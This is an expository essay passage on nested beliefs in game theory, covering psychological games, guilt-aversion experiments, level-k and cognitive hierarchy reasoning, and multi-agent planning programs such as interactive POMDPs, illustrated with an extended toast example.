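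This reasoning only works if players always take the best action, however small its advantage. If they accepted an action that was almost as good, they could randomize whenever the cups seemed nearly equal, and the contradiction would disappear. That seems closer to how people behave, so the result applies more to perfectly rational players than to two ordinary people who play each other for years.

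### A belief that Ann can't have

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a conflict in 2006 that involves no programs and no learning. In their terminology, Bob *assumes* something about Ann if it is his strongest belief about her. He considers every case in which it is true possible, and no others. They claim that the following is impossible:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

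To see why, ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, and suppose that she knows her own beliefs.

- **If she does**, then what she thinks Bob assumes about her is true. She can see this, so she believes that his assumption is right, which contradicts the answer.
- **If she doesn't**, then what she thinks Bob assumes about her is false. She can see this too, so she believes that his assumption is wrong, which again contradicts the answer.

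The same argument works for types. Let *D* be the set of Ann's types that believe Bob's assumption about her is wrong. Suppose one of Ann's types, *x*, is certain that Bob assumes *D*. Then *x* believes Bob's assumption is wrong exactly when *x* is not in *D*. This means *x* is in *D* if and only if it is not, so no such type can exist. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves has the same form.

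The contradiction depends on the word "assumes". If Bob merely believed that Ann was in *D*, he could also believe other things about her, and Ann could think he was wrong about one of those.

Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that a model of beliefs must have a gap if the players can reason about each other in the same logical language as the theorist who describes them. The gap is a statement about the other player that a player can think about but can't assume. This rules out a model with a type for every assumption that the language can express, but not Mertens and Zamir's universal type space, where the topology limits what a player can assume. Ann can still have all the beliefs she needs to decide about the toast, since those concern how likely Bob is to drink and what he expects of her.

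## 1989 to 2022: payoffs that depend on what others believe

In the ordinary toast, Ann cares about Bob's beliefs only because they affect what he does. If she knew in advance whether he would drink, she could ignore what he thinks. But people sometimes care about what someone else believes for its own sake. For example, a passenger who would feel guilty about disappointing her taxi driver tips as much as she thinks he expects. The ride is over and the driver has nothing left to decide, but she still has to work out how much he thinks she will tip.

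In *Psychological games and sequential rationality*, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) called such cases *psychological games*. Payoffs in these games depend on what the players do, as in ordinary games, but can also depend on what the players believe about each other's actions, about each other's beliefs about those actions, and so on. Harsanyi's games also contain belief hierarchies, but those concern facts such as whether Bob has given up alcohol, and the modeller takes them as given. A modeller can't take beliefs about Ann's choice as given, because her choice depends on them.

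### One decision with three equilibria

Suppose Ann has promised to join Bob for a toast but would now rather stay at home. If she keeps the promise, her payoff is 0. If she breaks it, her payoff is 1 minus her guilt, which is twice the probability Bob assigns to her coming. Only Ann has a decision to make.

She doesn't know Bob's probability, so she uses her estimate of it, *b*. Breaking the promise is then worth 1 − 2*b*. She keeps it if *b* is above ½, breaks it if *b* is below ½, and doesn't mind either way if *b* is exactly ½.

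Geanakoplos and his colleagues looked for equilibria in which everyone's beliefs are correct at every order. Ann's estimate must then match Bob's actual probability, which in turn must fit what she does. Three values meet both conditions:

- **1:** Bob is certain that she will come. Breaking the promise would give her −1, so she comes.
- **0:** Bob is certain that she won't come. Breaking the promise gives her 1, so she stays at home.
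- **½:** Both choices give her 0, so nothing about her payoffs contradicts Bob's uncertainty.

No other value works. At 0.7, for example, breaking the promise would give her −0.4, so she would definitely come, and Bob should have been certain of it.

Payoffs that depend only on what Ann does can't produce exactly three equilibria. If either keeping or breaking the promise is better for her, there is a single equilibrium. If the two tie, every probability of keeping it, from 0 to 1, is an equilibrium.

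Geanakoplos and his colleagues gave a numerical example of the same kind, which *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) presents in slightly modified form. Bob chooses whether to act boldly in front of Ann, who expects him to do so with probability *a*. He gets 2 − *a* if he acts boldly and 3 − 3*a* if he acts timidly, so acting boldly is better by 2*a* − 1. In the promise game, Ann's gain from keeping her promise has the same form, 2*b* − 1, so the two games have the same three equilibria.

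Their opening example is more like the two-cup game. A woman sends a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever he thinks is less likely. If he is certain of one, he gets the other. In the only equilibrium, she sends each gift with a probability of 50%. So even a single decision can go wrong in the same ways as the toast and the two cups.

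One can turn the promise back into an ordinary game by having Bob write down the probability that Ann will come. He earns more the more accurate it is, and her guilt depends on what he wrote. This game has the same three equilibria. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) discuss such conversions in their survey *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, published in a journal in 2022. They object that Bob doesn't actually write anything down, and that nobody has shown that the conversion works for every interesting psychological game. It does work for the promise, but ordinary game theory can't get the same result just by changing the payoffs for coming and staying at home.

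### How the order rises

Now suppose Bob doesn't want Ann to think he is counting on her. Coming alone lowers his payoff by 2*b*, where *b* is Ann's estimate of his expectation. Bringing a friend spares him the embarrassment but lowers his payoff by 1, so he brings one if he thinks *b* is above ½. That makes his choice depend on a third-order belief. If Ann would feel bad about making him worry, she needs a fourth-order belief.

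| Order | Belief | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's probability that Ann will come | determines Ann's guilt |
| 2 | Ann's estimate of that probability | decides whether she comes, and determines Bob's embarrassment |
| 3 | Bob's estimate of Ann's estimate | decides whether he brings a friend, and determines how much he worries |
| 4 | Ann's estimate of Bob's estimate | tells her how much he worries |

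In general, someone whose payoff depends on other people's beliefs of order *k* needs a belief of order *k* + 1 to make a decision. In equilibrium this adds no work, because all the beliefs are correct and the four numbers in the table are the same. If people may be wrong about each other, all four can differ.

Most of the emotions that economists have modelled involve only the first two orders of belief. Battigalli and Dufwenberg say in their survey that it is nearly always enough to let payoffs depend on first-order beliefs, so that players decide using second-order ones. An exception is *guilt from blame*, which they proposed in 2007. Ann dislikes being blamed for letting Bob down, and how much he blames her depends on how much he thinks, at the end of the game, she had expected to disappoint him.

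The two kinds of guilt can lead to different choices. Suppose one train in six doesn't run, and Bob can't find out whether Ann's did. If he is certain that she would come if she could, he will assume her train didn't run, so she can stay at home without him blaming her. Ordinary guilt would still make her go, because her absence would disappoint him whatever he thought the reason was. If Bob can check whether the train ran, the prospect of blame also gives her a reason to go.

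### When a move reveals a belief

Geanakoplos and his colleagues let payoffs depend only on the beliefs that players hold before the game starts. In 2009, Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that change as players watch each other move. They also let a player's payoff depend directly on others' beliefs and plans, and studied what players can work out without assuming an equilibrium.

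In one of their examples, Ann decides whether to trust Bob. She can split some money so that they get $1 each, or let it grow to $4 and leave it with Bob, who then either shares it equally or takes everything. Guilt lowers his payoff by 2.5 for every dollar Ann gets below what she expected. If she thought he would share with probability *a*, she expected 2*a* dollars, so taking everything gives him 4 − 5*a*. Sharing gives him 2, which is better if he thinks *a* is above 40%.

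This game also has three equilibria, in which *a* is 100%, 40% or 0%, and Ann trusts Bob only in the first. But Bob sees Ann's move before he chooses. If she trusts him, she gives up a certain $1, which makes sense only if 2*a* is at least 1, so *a* must be at least 50%. That is above 40%, so he shares. Ann can work this out beforehand, so she trusts him. Bob learns enough about her expectations from her move to end the nesting after a few steps.

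If Bob's guilt is only 1.2 per dollar, he needs *a* to be above 83%, so knowing that it is at least 50% isn't enough. Giving Ann more options can solve this. Suppose she can choose among ten projects, which pay Ann and Bob $1.10 each, $1.20 each, and so on up to $2 each if Bob shares.

1. If Ann picks the first project over a certain $1, she must think Bob is at least 1/1.10, or 91%, likely to share. That is enough to make him share, so she can count on getting $1.10.
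2. If she picks the second project instead, she must expect at least $1.10 from it. It pays $1.20, so she must think he is at least 92% likely to share, and again he shares.
3. The same reasoning continues up to the tenth project. Ann could have had $1.90 from the ninth, so she must think Bob is at least 95% likely to share the $2.

Ann therefore picks the tenth project and Bob shares. A shorter chain of beliefs about beliefs couldn't produce this outcome. This outcome depends on Bob believing that Ann chose by this reasoning. If he thinks she picked the project by mistake, or because she is reckless, he learns nothing about what she expected.

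Judging moves by the intentions behind them can also start a loop. In 1993, the economist Matthew Rabin modelled people who want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who aren't, and Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended his model to sequences of moves in 2004. In one of their examples, Ann can either leave Bob with 5 or let him choose which of them gets 9 and which gets 1. If she is certain he will take the 9, letting him choose is generous, so he rewards her by giving her the 9. If she is certain he will give it to her, letting him choose is greedy, so he punishes her by taking it. Any definite expectation she has of him is therefore wrong if he cares enough about reciprocity.

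### One person's expectations of herself

Nested expectations can cause trouble even with one person. Suppose Ann can take 60 cents or toss a coin for $2 or nothing. If she gets less than she expected, each missing dollar costs her 2 in disappointment. What she expected depends on what she planned to do:

| | Takes the 60 cents | Tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned to take the 60 cents** | 0.60 | 0.40 on average |
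| **Planned to toss the coin** | −0.20 | 0 on average |

In both rows, she does best by keeping to her plan. If she has planned to toss the coin, she expects $1, so taking 60 cents feels like losing 40. Either plan is reasonable once she has made it, so she can't choose between them by asking which one she would carry out.

In another version, neither definite plan is consistent. Suppose the certain amount is 50 cents, Ann doesn't mind falling short by up to 50 cents, and each dollar of shortfall beyond that lowers her payoff by 4. If she plans to take the 50 cents, tossing the coin gives her an average payoff of 1, because even if she loses, she falls short by no more than she minds. But if she plans to toss it, the coin is worth 0 on average and the 50 cents are worth 0.5. So whichever option she definitely plans on, she prefers the other. The only consistent plan is to toss the coin with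 probability ½. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe such a plan as an equilibrium within one person.

In these models, emotions are part of the payoff but don't impair people's thinking. In Bocconi University's *Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli says the theory can't yet represent how anxiety and anger interfere with reasoning.

### Do people act on what others expect?

In 2000, Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy asked people how much they expected to receive from another participant, and asked the givers to guess those answers. They paid both groups for accuracy. Givers who thought the other person expected more tended to give more.

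In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested whether promises work by raising expectations. In their game, the first player can stay out and get 5, or trust the second player. The second player can then take 14 and leave the first with nothing, or take 10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of 12. A first player who gets nothing can't tell whether the second player was selfish or the draw was unlucky.

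Suppose the second player loses half a point in guilt for every point by which the first player's average payoff falls short of what the first player expected. Taking the 14 is then worth 14 − 5*q*, where *q* is the probability the first player gave to cooperation. The second player cooperates if they believe *q* is above 80%. A promise that raises *q* from 60% to 90% is therefore worth keeping, as long as the second player realises it had this effect. Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises increased cooperation, and that players' beliefs fitted this explanation.

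But people who are going to cooperate anyway may assume that others think as they do and so expect cooperation. Their choices would then shape their beliefs, not the reverse. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking recipients what they expected and telling the person deciding. They ran three experiments: one in which a person divides money, a trust game in which both players can see what happened, and another in which the second player's choice is hidden. The correlation between the recipient's expectation and the other person's generosity was close to zero in all three.

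Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that the people deciding knew the recipients had not been warned that their answers would be passed on, and so may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding. But if the recipients had been warned, they could have exaggerated their expectations to get more. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why suspicion would eliminate the effect in three different games.

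Another possible reply is that people respond to expectations in opposite ways. Some like to give more than the other person expects, and enjoy it more when expectations are low. Others may resent a demanding recipient, as a passenger might if her driver expected everything in her wallet. If a group includes these people as well as guilt-averse ones, the average correlation could be near zero even though many individuals care about expectations. Guilt would still motivate some people, but expectations would be a poor guide to how a stranger will behave.

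Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested a simpler explanation, that people keep promises because they made them. After the players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners and told only those who would decide whether to keep a promise. A player with a new partner could still disappoint that partner's expectations, but had made them no promise to break. Vanberg concluded that changes in expectations can't account for the effect of promises.

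*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a replication of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with a double-blind procedure, so that participants wouldn't worry about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. This suggests that people keep promises for internal reasons, but it doesn't show whether they do so from guilt about disappointing others' expectations or from a dislike of breaking their word. Later experimenters randomly varied expectations, and in one case promises as well. According to the survey, the debate continues, with some studies supporting guilt and others a preference for keeping promises. The evidence that promises matter is much stronger than the evidence that they work through second-order beliefs.

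Lying experiments give clearer evidence that people care what others believe about them. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die in private and report a number from 0 to 5, which determined their pay. If everyone were honest, each number would come up 16.7% of the time, and if everyone cared only about money, they would all report 5. Instead, 35% reported 5 and 25% reported 4. Many of the 4s were probably lies, even though 4 paid less than 5, so a natural explanation is that people want to cheat without seeming to. A partial lie can't protect someone's reputation if the observer knows the true number. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2018) let the observer see the roll as well, behaviour moved towards either telling the truth or lying as much as possible.

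### When each person's welfare includes the other's

Besides caring about what Bob believes, Ann may care about his welfare, which may in turn depend on hers. Suppose the evening is worth 3 to each of them directly, and each also gains half of the other's total payoff. To calculate her own total, Ann needs Bob's, which includes half of hers.

Unrolling gives 3 if she counts only her own enjoyment, 4.5 if she adds half of Bob's 3, then 5.25, 5.625 and so on towards 6. She can also get this by solving *x* = 3 + *x*/2. More generally, let Ann's direct enjoyment be *a* and Bob's be *b*, and let Ann give weight *s* to Bob's total while he gives weight *t* to hers. Substituting one total into the other gives:

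Ann's total = (*a* + *sb*) / (1 − *st*)

As long as *st* is below 1, the denominator is positive, so it doesn't affect which outcomes she prefers. She chooses exactly as if she gave weight *s* to Bob's direct enjoyment and ignored the rest of the chain.

It fails when the product of the weights reaches 1. If Ann and Bob each give the other's total a weight of 1, Ann's total has to be 3 more than Bob's and Bob's has to be 3 more than Ann's, which is impossible. The same happens with weights of 2 and ½. When the product is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense. With weights of 2, both totals are −3. If Ann's direct enjoyment rises from 3 to 4, her total falls to about −3.3. Bob's falls too, so two people who care deeply about each other would both prefer that Ann enjoy the evening less. Unrolling never reaches this solution because the totals keep growing, as the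 pours did when the product of the slopes was above 1.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) used the theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices to study when such equations give each person a single ranking of outcomes. Each person has a row in the matrix, with a 1 on the diagonal and minus the weights they give to the others elsewhere. The diagonal is dominant if the units of each person's welfare can be chosen so that every 1 is larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, ignoring minus signs. For two people, this means the product of their weights is below 1.

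In larger groups, checking each pair isn't enough. Suppose three friends each give a weight of ½ to each of the other two. The product of the weights between any two friends is only ¼, but each friend's total would have to satisfy *x* = 3 + *x*, which has no solution. With weights of 0.4, the equation is *x* = 3 + 0.8*x*, and each friend's total is 15.

The numbers being added can also represent feelings about beliefs. In the 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider two people who each have a feeling such as guilt and also care about the other's total. Each total then depends on beliefs of every order. If each person gives the other's total a weight of ½, each order of belief counts half as much as the one before, as in the pouring game. This is one of the few cases in which the payoffs themselves contain the whole infinite hierarchy, but cutting it off still changes very little.

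### Caring about what kind of person the other is

Ann's concern for Bob may depend on whether he is a generous person. In 1998, the economist David Levine proposed a model in which everyone has a fixed level of altruism, which is negative for spiteful people. The weight Ann gives to Bob's payoff is

(Ann's altruism + *λ* × Bob's altruism) / (1 + *λ*)

where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much his character matters to her. Suppose *λ* is ½ and Ann's altruism is 0.4. If Bob's is also 0.4, she gives his payoff a weight of 0.4. If he is spiteful, at −0.8, the weight is zero.

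The formula doesn't loop, because it uses Bob's fixed altruism rather than the weight he gives to Ann's payoff. But Ann usually can't observe his altruism, so she has to judge it from what he does. He may then act generously to make her think well of him, and she has to allow for that.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, let attitudes depend on each other more directly. Their *behavioural types* describe a person's observable characteristics and personality, which includes how they treat people of other types. Describing Bob's type therefore involves describing Ann's, which in turn involves describing Bob's. They handle this with a canonical space of types, whose role for attitudes is similar to that of the universal type space for beliefs. Their reciprocity model can distinguish a person who is generous because it benefits them from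 one who is generous by nature, even when both give the same amount.

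## 1991 to 2015: reasoning that stops after a few levels

When Ann unrolled the calls between `ann` and `bob`, she replaced the missing base case with a guess at the result of the innermost call. In the 1990s, experimental economists turned this shortcut into a theory of how people reason, and computer scientists built it into programs.

### Level-k reasoning

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, developed *level-k reasoning* in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, and theorists often assume this player picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on up to some level *k*.

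This always produces an answer, though not always a useful one. Level 0 replaces Ann's starting guess, so the three games end much as they did when she unrolled the calls. If a level-0 player in the pouring game averages 5 cl, the next levels pour 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125 cl, so the level hardly matters. At the toast, if a level-0 player chooses at random, Ann abstains at every level from 1 upwards. With the two cups, a random level-0 player gives a level-1 player no reason to prefer either cup, and any bias towards one cup starts the cycle again.

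### Guessing two thirds of the average

Nagel (1995) tested the idea with a numerical version of Keynes's newspaper contest. Groups of 15 to 18 students each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won a prize. Repeated elimination rules out guesses above 66.7, then those above 44.4, and so on until only 0 is left.

A level-0 player who picks at random averages 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In Nagel's first round, guesses averaged about 37 and clustered near 33 and 22. Few people went below 10, and nobody chose 0. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005 with a prize of 5,000 kroner, 19,196 people took part. Their guesses averaged about 33, again with peaks at 33.3 and 22.2. The winning number was therefore about 22, and a reader who had followed the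 elimination to 0 would have lost.

These peaks are good evidence that many people reason in steps from 50, but weaker evidence about any one person, because we can tell from a guess how many steps someone took only if we know where they started. Someone who guesses 22.2 may have taken two steps from 50 or three steps from 75, or may just have had a hunch. When Nagel's groups played again, their guesses fell from round to round, but they weren't necessarily thinking more deeply, since each round gave them a lower average to start from.

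### Responding to a mixture of levels

A level-2 player in this theory believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is odd for someone who has just imagined a level-0 player. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) proposed the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the share of people at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

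share at level *k* = e^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *τ* is the average level in the population. They found that a value of about 1.5 fits the data from many games. A player at level *k* knows the relative sizes of the groups at lower levels but ignores everyone at level *k* or above.

At *τ* = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player ignores the rest and so thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game, the expected average is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the player guesses 26.7. The same calculation gives the other guesses, assuming a group large enough that one person's number hardly affects the average:

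| Level | Share of people | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3. Someone who could reason forever would still guess about 22, because few other people reason that far. The model therefore limits the effect of the regress in this game without assuming that anybody runs out of mental capacity. It also predicts an average guess of 33.5, close to the Danish result.

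### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein (2012) designed a game with a more obvious starting point. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who doesn't think about the other player should ask for 20. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17.

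In equilibrium, players randomize among several requests. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so every other request they use must also pay 20 on average. Asking for 19 does if the other player asks for 20 with probability 5%, asking for 18 does if the other player asks for 19 with probability 10%, and so on. The table compares these probabilities with the choices of 108 economics students and shows each request's average payoff against them.

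| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average payoff against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which fits one to three steps of reasoning. In equilibrium, only 45% would. Arad and Rubinstein also tried a version in which 20 was more attractive and one in which undercutting the other player cost less. Neither version made people reason more deeply.

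But the last column of the table shows that 17 was the most profitable request. A student who could reason ten steps and correctly predicted the others' requests would also have asked for 17. So the experiment measures only how many steps people took, which may be fewer than they were capable of.

### Four players in a ring

Terri Kneeland (2015) avoided assumptions about level 0. In her *ring games*, four players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. One of the fourth player's actions is best whatever the first player does.

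Each person played every position in two versions of the game. The versions differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, which changed that player's best action. A rational person therefore changes action in the fourth position. In the third position, their own payoffs are the same in both versions, so they have a reason to change only if they think the fourth player is rational. In the second position, they also have to think that the third player believes the fourth is rational. The first position requires one more level of belief about the other players.

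Kneeland assumed that people who reason only to a low order don't react to payoffs further round the ring. Her 80 subjects divided as follows:

| What a person's choices indicate | Share |
|---|---|
| They are rational | 93% |
| They also believe that others are rational | 71% |
| They also believe that others believe this | 44% |
| They also believe that others believe the previous line | 22% |

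Each row includes the people in the rows below it. The 22% may have been able to reason further, but a ring of four can't measure that. Confused people who happen to change their action at the right moment can also look more sophisticated than they are. Even so, this is the best of the three designs for measuring orders of rationality, because it doesn't require guessing where anyone's reasoning starts.

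It still doesn't distinguish inability from low expectations of other players. A person who keeps the same action in the second position may have lost track of the chain, or may follow it but doubt that the third player can.

### Can't go on, or see no reason to?

A two-person version of the guessing game shows that some people do miss steps. Two thirds of the average is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number wins and choosing 0 can't lose. Brit Grosskopf and Nagel found that most people still chose a higher number the first time they played. Low expectations of the other player can't explain this, because 0 is the right choice against anyone.

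Other experiments suggest that expectations matter too. Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012) varied what people in a guessing game knew about their opponents, and many guessed lower when they faced graduate students. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016) used a modified version of the shekel game. People reasoned further when there was more to gain, and their choices depended on whom they were playing. A person's level can therefore change. It seems to depend on their ability, on how much effort they think is worthwhile and on their opinion of the other player, and researchers can't separate these factors from a single choice.

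### The same cut in software

Programmers also have to stop the recursion somewhere. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee began developing the *Recursive Modeling Method* in 1991, and the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) lists that early work among the first models of this kind of reasoning. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) describes the method as giving each agent a tree of payoff tables. Ann's own table is at the top of her tree. Below it are the tables she thinks Bob may have, then the ones she thinks he attributes to her, and so on. The tree stops where her information runs out, and there the program can treat every action as equally likely.

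Suppose it is Bob's birthday, and drinking together is worth 4 to each of them instead of 2. The threshold for drinking then falls from 60% to 43%. Ann thinks it 80% likely that Bob is his usual self and 20% likely that he has given up alcohol. Her program works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

1. Usual Bob imagines an Ann who has no idea what he will do and gives him a 50% chance of drinking. That is above 43%, so the imagined Ann drinks.
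2. Usual Bob expects this, so he drinks. A Bob who has given up alcohol abstains.
3. The real Ann therefore expects Bob to drink with probability 80%, and she drinks.

On an ordinary evening, the imagined Ann would need 60%, so she would abstain, and so would everyone above her in the tree. As in level-k reasoning, the assumption at the bottom determines the result.

### Keeping track of another agent's beliefs

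A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a standard model of a single agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and revises them after each observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, extended this model to *interactive POMDPs*, in which an agent also has beliefs about what other agents believe.

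Their example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door has a payoff of 10, opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100, and listening for a growl has a payoff of −1. A growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Ann and Bob play at the same time, each for their own payoff. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, which makes earlier growls useless. Ann therefore needs to know whether Bob is about to open a door.

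At level 0, Bob has beliefs only about the tiger, and treats Ann as random noise. At level 1, Ann has beliefs about the tiger and about Bob's level-0 belief. Suppose she gives each door a probability of 50% and knows that Bob does too. One update runs as follows:

1. Ann works out what Bob will do. At 50% he is far too unsure to open a door, so he listens.
2. She works out what he may then believe. If he hears a growl on the left, he becomes 85% sure that the tiger is there. If he hears one on the right, his probability for the left falls to 15%.
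3. She combines these possibilities with the tiger's position. The tiger is on the left with probability 50%, and Bob then hears it correctly 85% of the time, so that combination gets 42.5%.
4. Ann hears a growl on the left and no creak from a door. She multiplies the left-hand cases by 0.85 and the right-hand ones by 0.15, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Tiger | Bob's probability for the left | Ann's belief after step 3 | Ann's belief after step 4 |
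|---|---|---|---|
| left | 85% | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| left | 15% | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| right | 85% | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| right | 15% | 42.5% | 12.75% |

Ann is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that Bob leans the same way. She can also tell that he probably won't open a door yet, since 85% isn't enough.

This makes her predictions much sharper. In a three-turn version where Ann starts with no idea what Bob believes, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that after one growl she expects him to listen with probability 96.6%. If she treated his actions as noise, she would expect him to listen with probability 80% on every turn.

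To update a level-2 belief, Ann has to run Bob's level-1 update, which runs her own level-0 update. With infinite nesting, there is no innermost update, so the calculation can't finish. A program can get closer to the answer by adding levels, but never reaches it. Also, most infinite belief hierarchies correspond to no program, because programs are finite texts that can be put in a numbered list, and there are too many hierarchies for any such list. For these reasons, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the nesting at a chosen level and accept that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

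### What each extra level costs

If Ann considers *M* possible models at each level, solving her problem at level *l* means solving roughly *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 10,000 at level 4. Even one POMDP is hard to solve, and no program can solve every POMDP if the number of turns is unlimited.

More agents make this worse. With five agents, Ann models four others, each of whom models four others, and so on. At depth four, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 chains of who models whom. With ten agents, there are 6,561. If Ann is also unsure which of two models fits each agent, the count for five agents rises from 256 to 4,096.

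A program can avoid much of this work if many chains lead to the same calculation. When all five agents agree about what everyone is like, the program can solve each agent's problem once per level and reuse the results, which takes about 20 calculations instead of hundreds. It needs far more calculations when the chains differ, for example because Bob and Carol disagree about Dave. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduced the work by sampling some of the possible beliefs. But its method drew the same number of samples at every level, so the total still grew exponentially with depth.

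Stopping after a few levels saves computation, but the prediction can depend heavily on the depth chosen. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) discusses programs that choose randomly and model each other. Alice and Bob want to meet, Bob has left his phone at home, and each normally goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. In the earlier programs that Tolpin and Dobkin criticize, Alice adjusts her own probability to account for Bob's, and the programmer fixes the depth in advance. If she considers only his habits, she goes to the first bar with probability 60%. One more level makes it 65%, and ten levels make it 90%. Tolpin and Dobkin object that Alice's deliberation is irrational whatever the depth. If she wants to meet Bob and knows that he prefers the first bar, she should always go there, which she can work out in one step.

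### Loops instead of cuts

Gal and Pfeffer offer an alternative to cutting the reasoning off after a few levels. In their diagrams, each block describes one way an agent might see a decision, and an arrow leads from it to the block that the agent attributes to someone else. The arrows can form a loop. In one example, two baseball managers disagree about a runner's speed. Bob thinks the runner is slow. He believes that Alice thinks the runner is fast, and that she expects him to reason this way. Two blocks that point to each other are enough to describe the whole regress.

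To solve a loop, the program looks for an equilibrium across all the blocks, so no level has to be the last. This works much like Harsanyi's types, and it brings back the problem of choosing between equilibria when there are several. The standard algorithms pick one arbitrarily. At the toast, Ann would get an answer but have no reason to think that Bob's program had picked the same one.

Models can also stop nesting beliefs altogether. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Tasha Kim represents the beliefs of a whole group as a single point in a low-dimensional space. The point moves as agents make observations and compare their beliefs with those of a few neighbours. In tests with up to 40 agents, doubling the group roughly doubled the computing time, but multiplied it by about 3.5 for a program that nested beliefs two deep.

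When 40% of the observations were misleading, 95% of Kim's agents chose the right option, compared with 76% when agents averaged their beliefs. In a search task with reliable observations, averaging did just as well. Kim ran only ten trials per method in these two tasks and calls the results preliminary. The method covers only first-order beliefs. It may help robots agree on where something is, but it can't represent what Ann thinks Bob expects of her.

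### Can everyone be one step ahead?

A level-k player believes that the others are exactly one level below, so two such players can never both be right. If Ann is at level 3 and is right that Bob is at level 2, he wrongly believes that she is at level 1. If both are at level 3, both are wrong. A player who is wrong gives the other's actual level a probability of zero, so the two players' beliefs don't both contain even the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer required for learning.

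Economists can fairly defend the theory as a description of how people think, since people often do believe they are a step ahead, and the peaks at 33 and 22 support it. But Ann can't use the theory as advice, because she would have to believe something about Bob that she knows he could believe about her with equal justification.

The cognitive hierarchy model makes the error smaller. At *τ* = 1.5, a level-2 player ignores 44% of the population, a level-3 player 19% and a level-4 player 7%. But a level-3 player still assumes that everyone else reasons at a lower level. If players allow for others at their own level, the calculation refers to itself again. Suppose Ann thinks half of the others in the guessing game will choose 33.3 and the other half reason exactly as she does. Her guess *x* must then be two thirds of the average of 33.3 and *x*, which gives 16.7. This guess is a fixed point.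 If she thinks everyone reasons as she does, the fixed point is 0, which is the game's equilibrium.

The mistake matters more in some games than in others. If Ann and Bob are both at level 3 in the pouring game, they each pour 4.125 cl and miss their best response by about 0.06 cl. In the two-cup game, a drinker who misjudges the poisoner's level by two steps drinks the poison.

Players who meet repeatedly can also learn each other's level. Gal and Pfeffer built a rock-paper-scissors program that does this, inspired by Iocaine Powder, a champion program that shares its name with the poison in *The Princess Bride*. Suppose a simple predictor expects Alice to play rock. Bob should then play paper. If Alice foresees this, she plays scissors, so Bob should play rock. If she foresees that too, she plays paper, so Bob should play scissors. After that the moves repeat, so Bob only has to consider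 three versions of Alice. The program starts with random weights on the three versions and adjusts the weights after every round.

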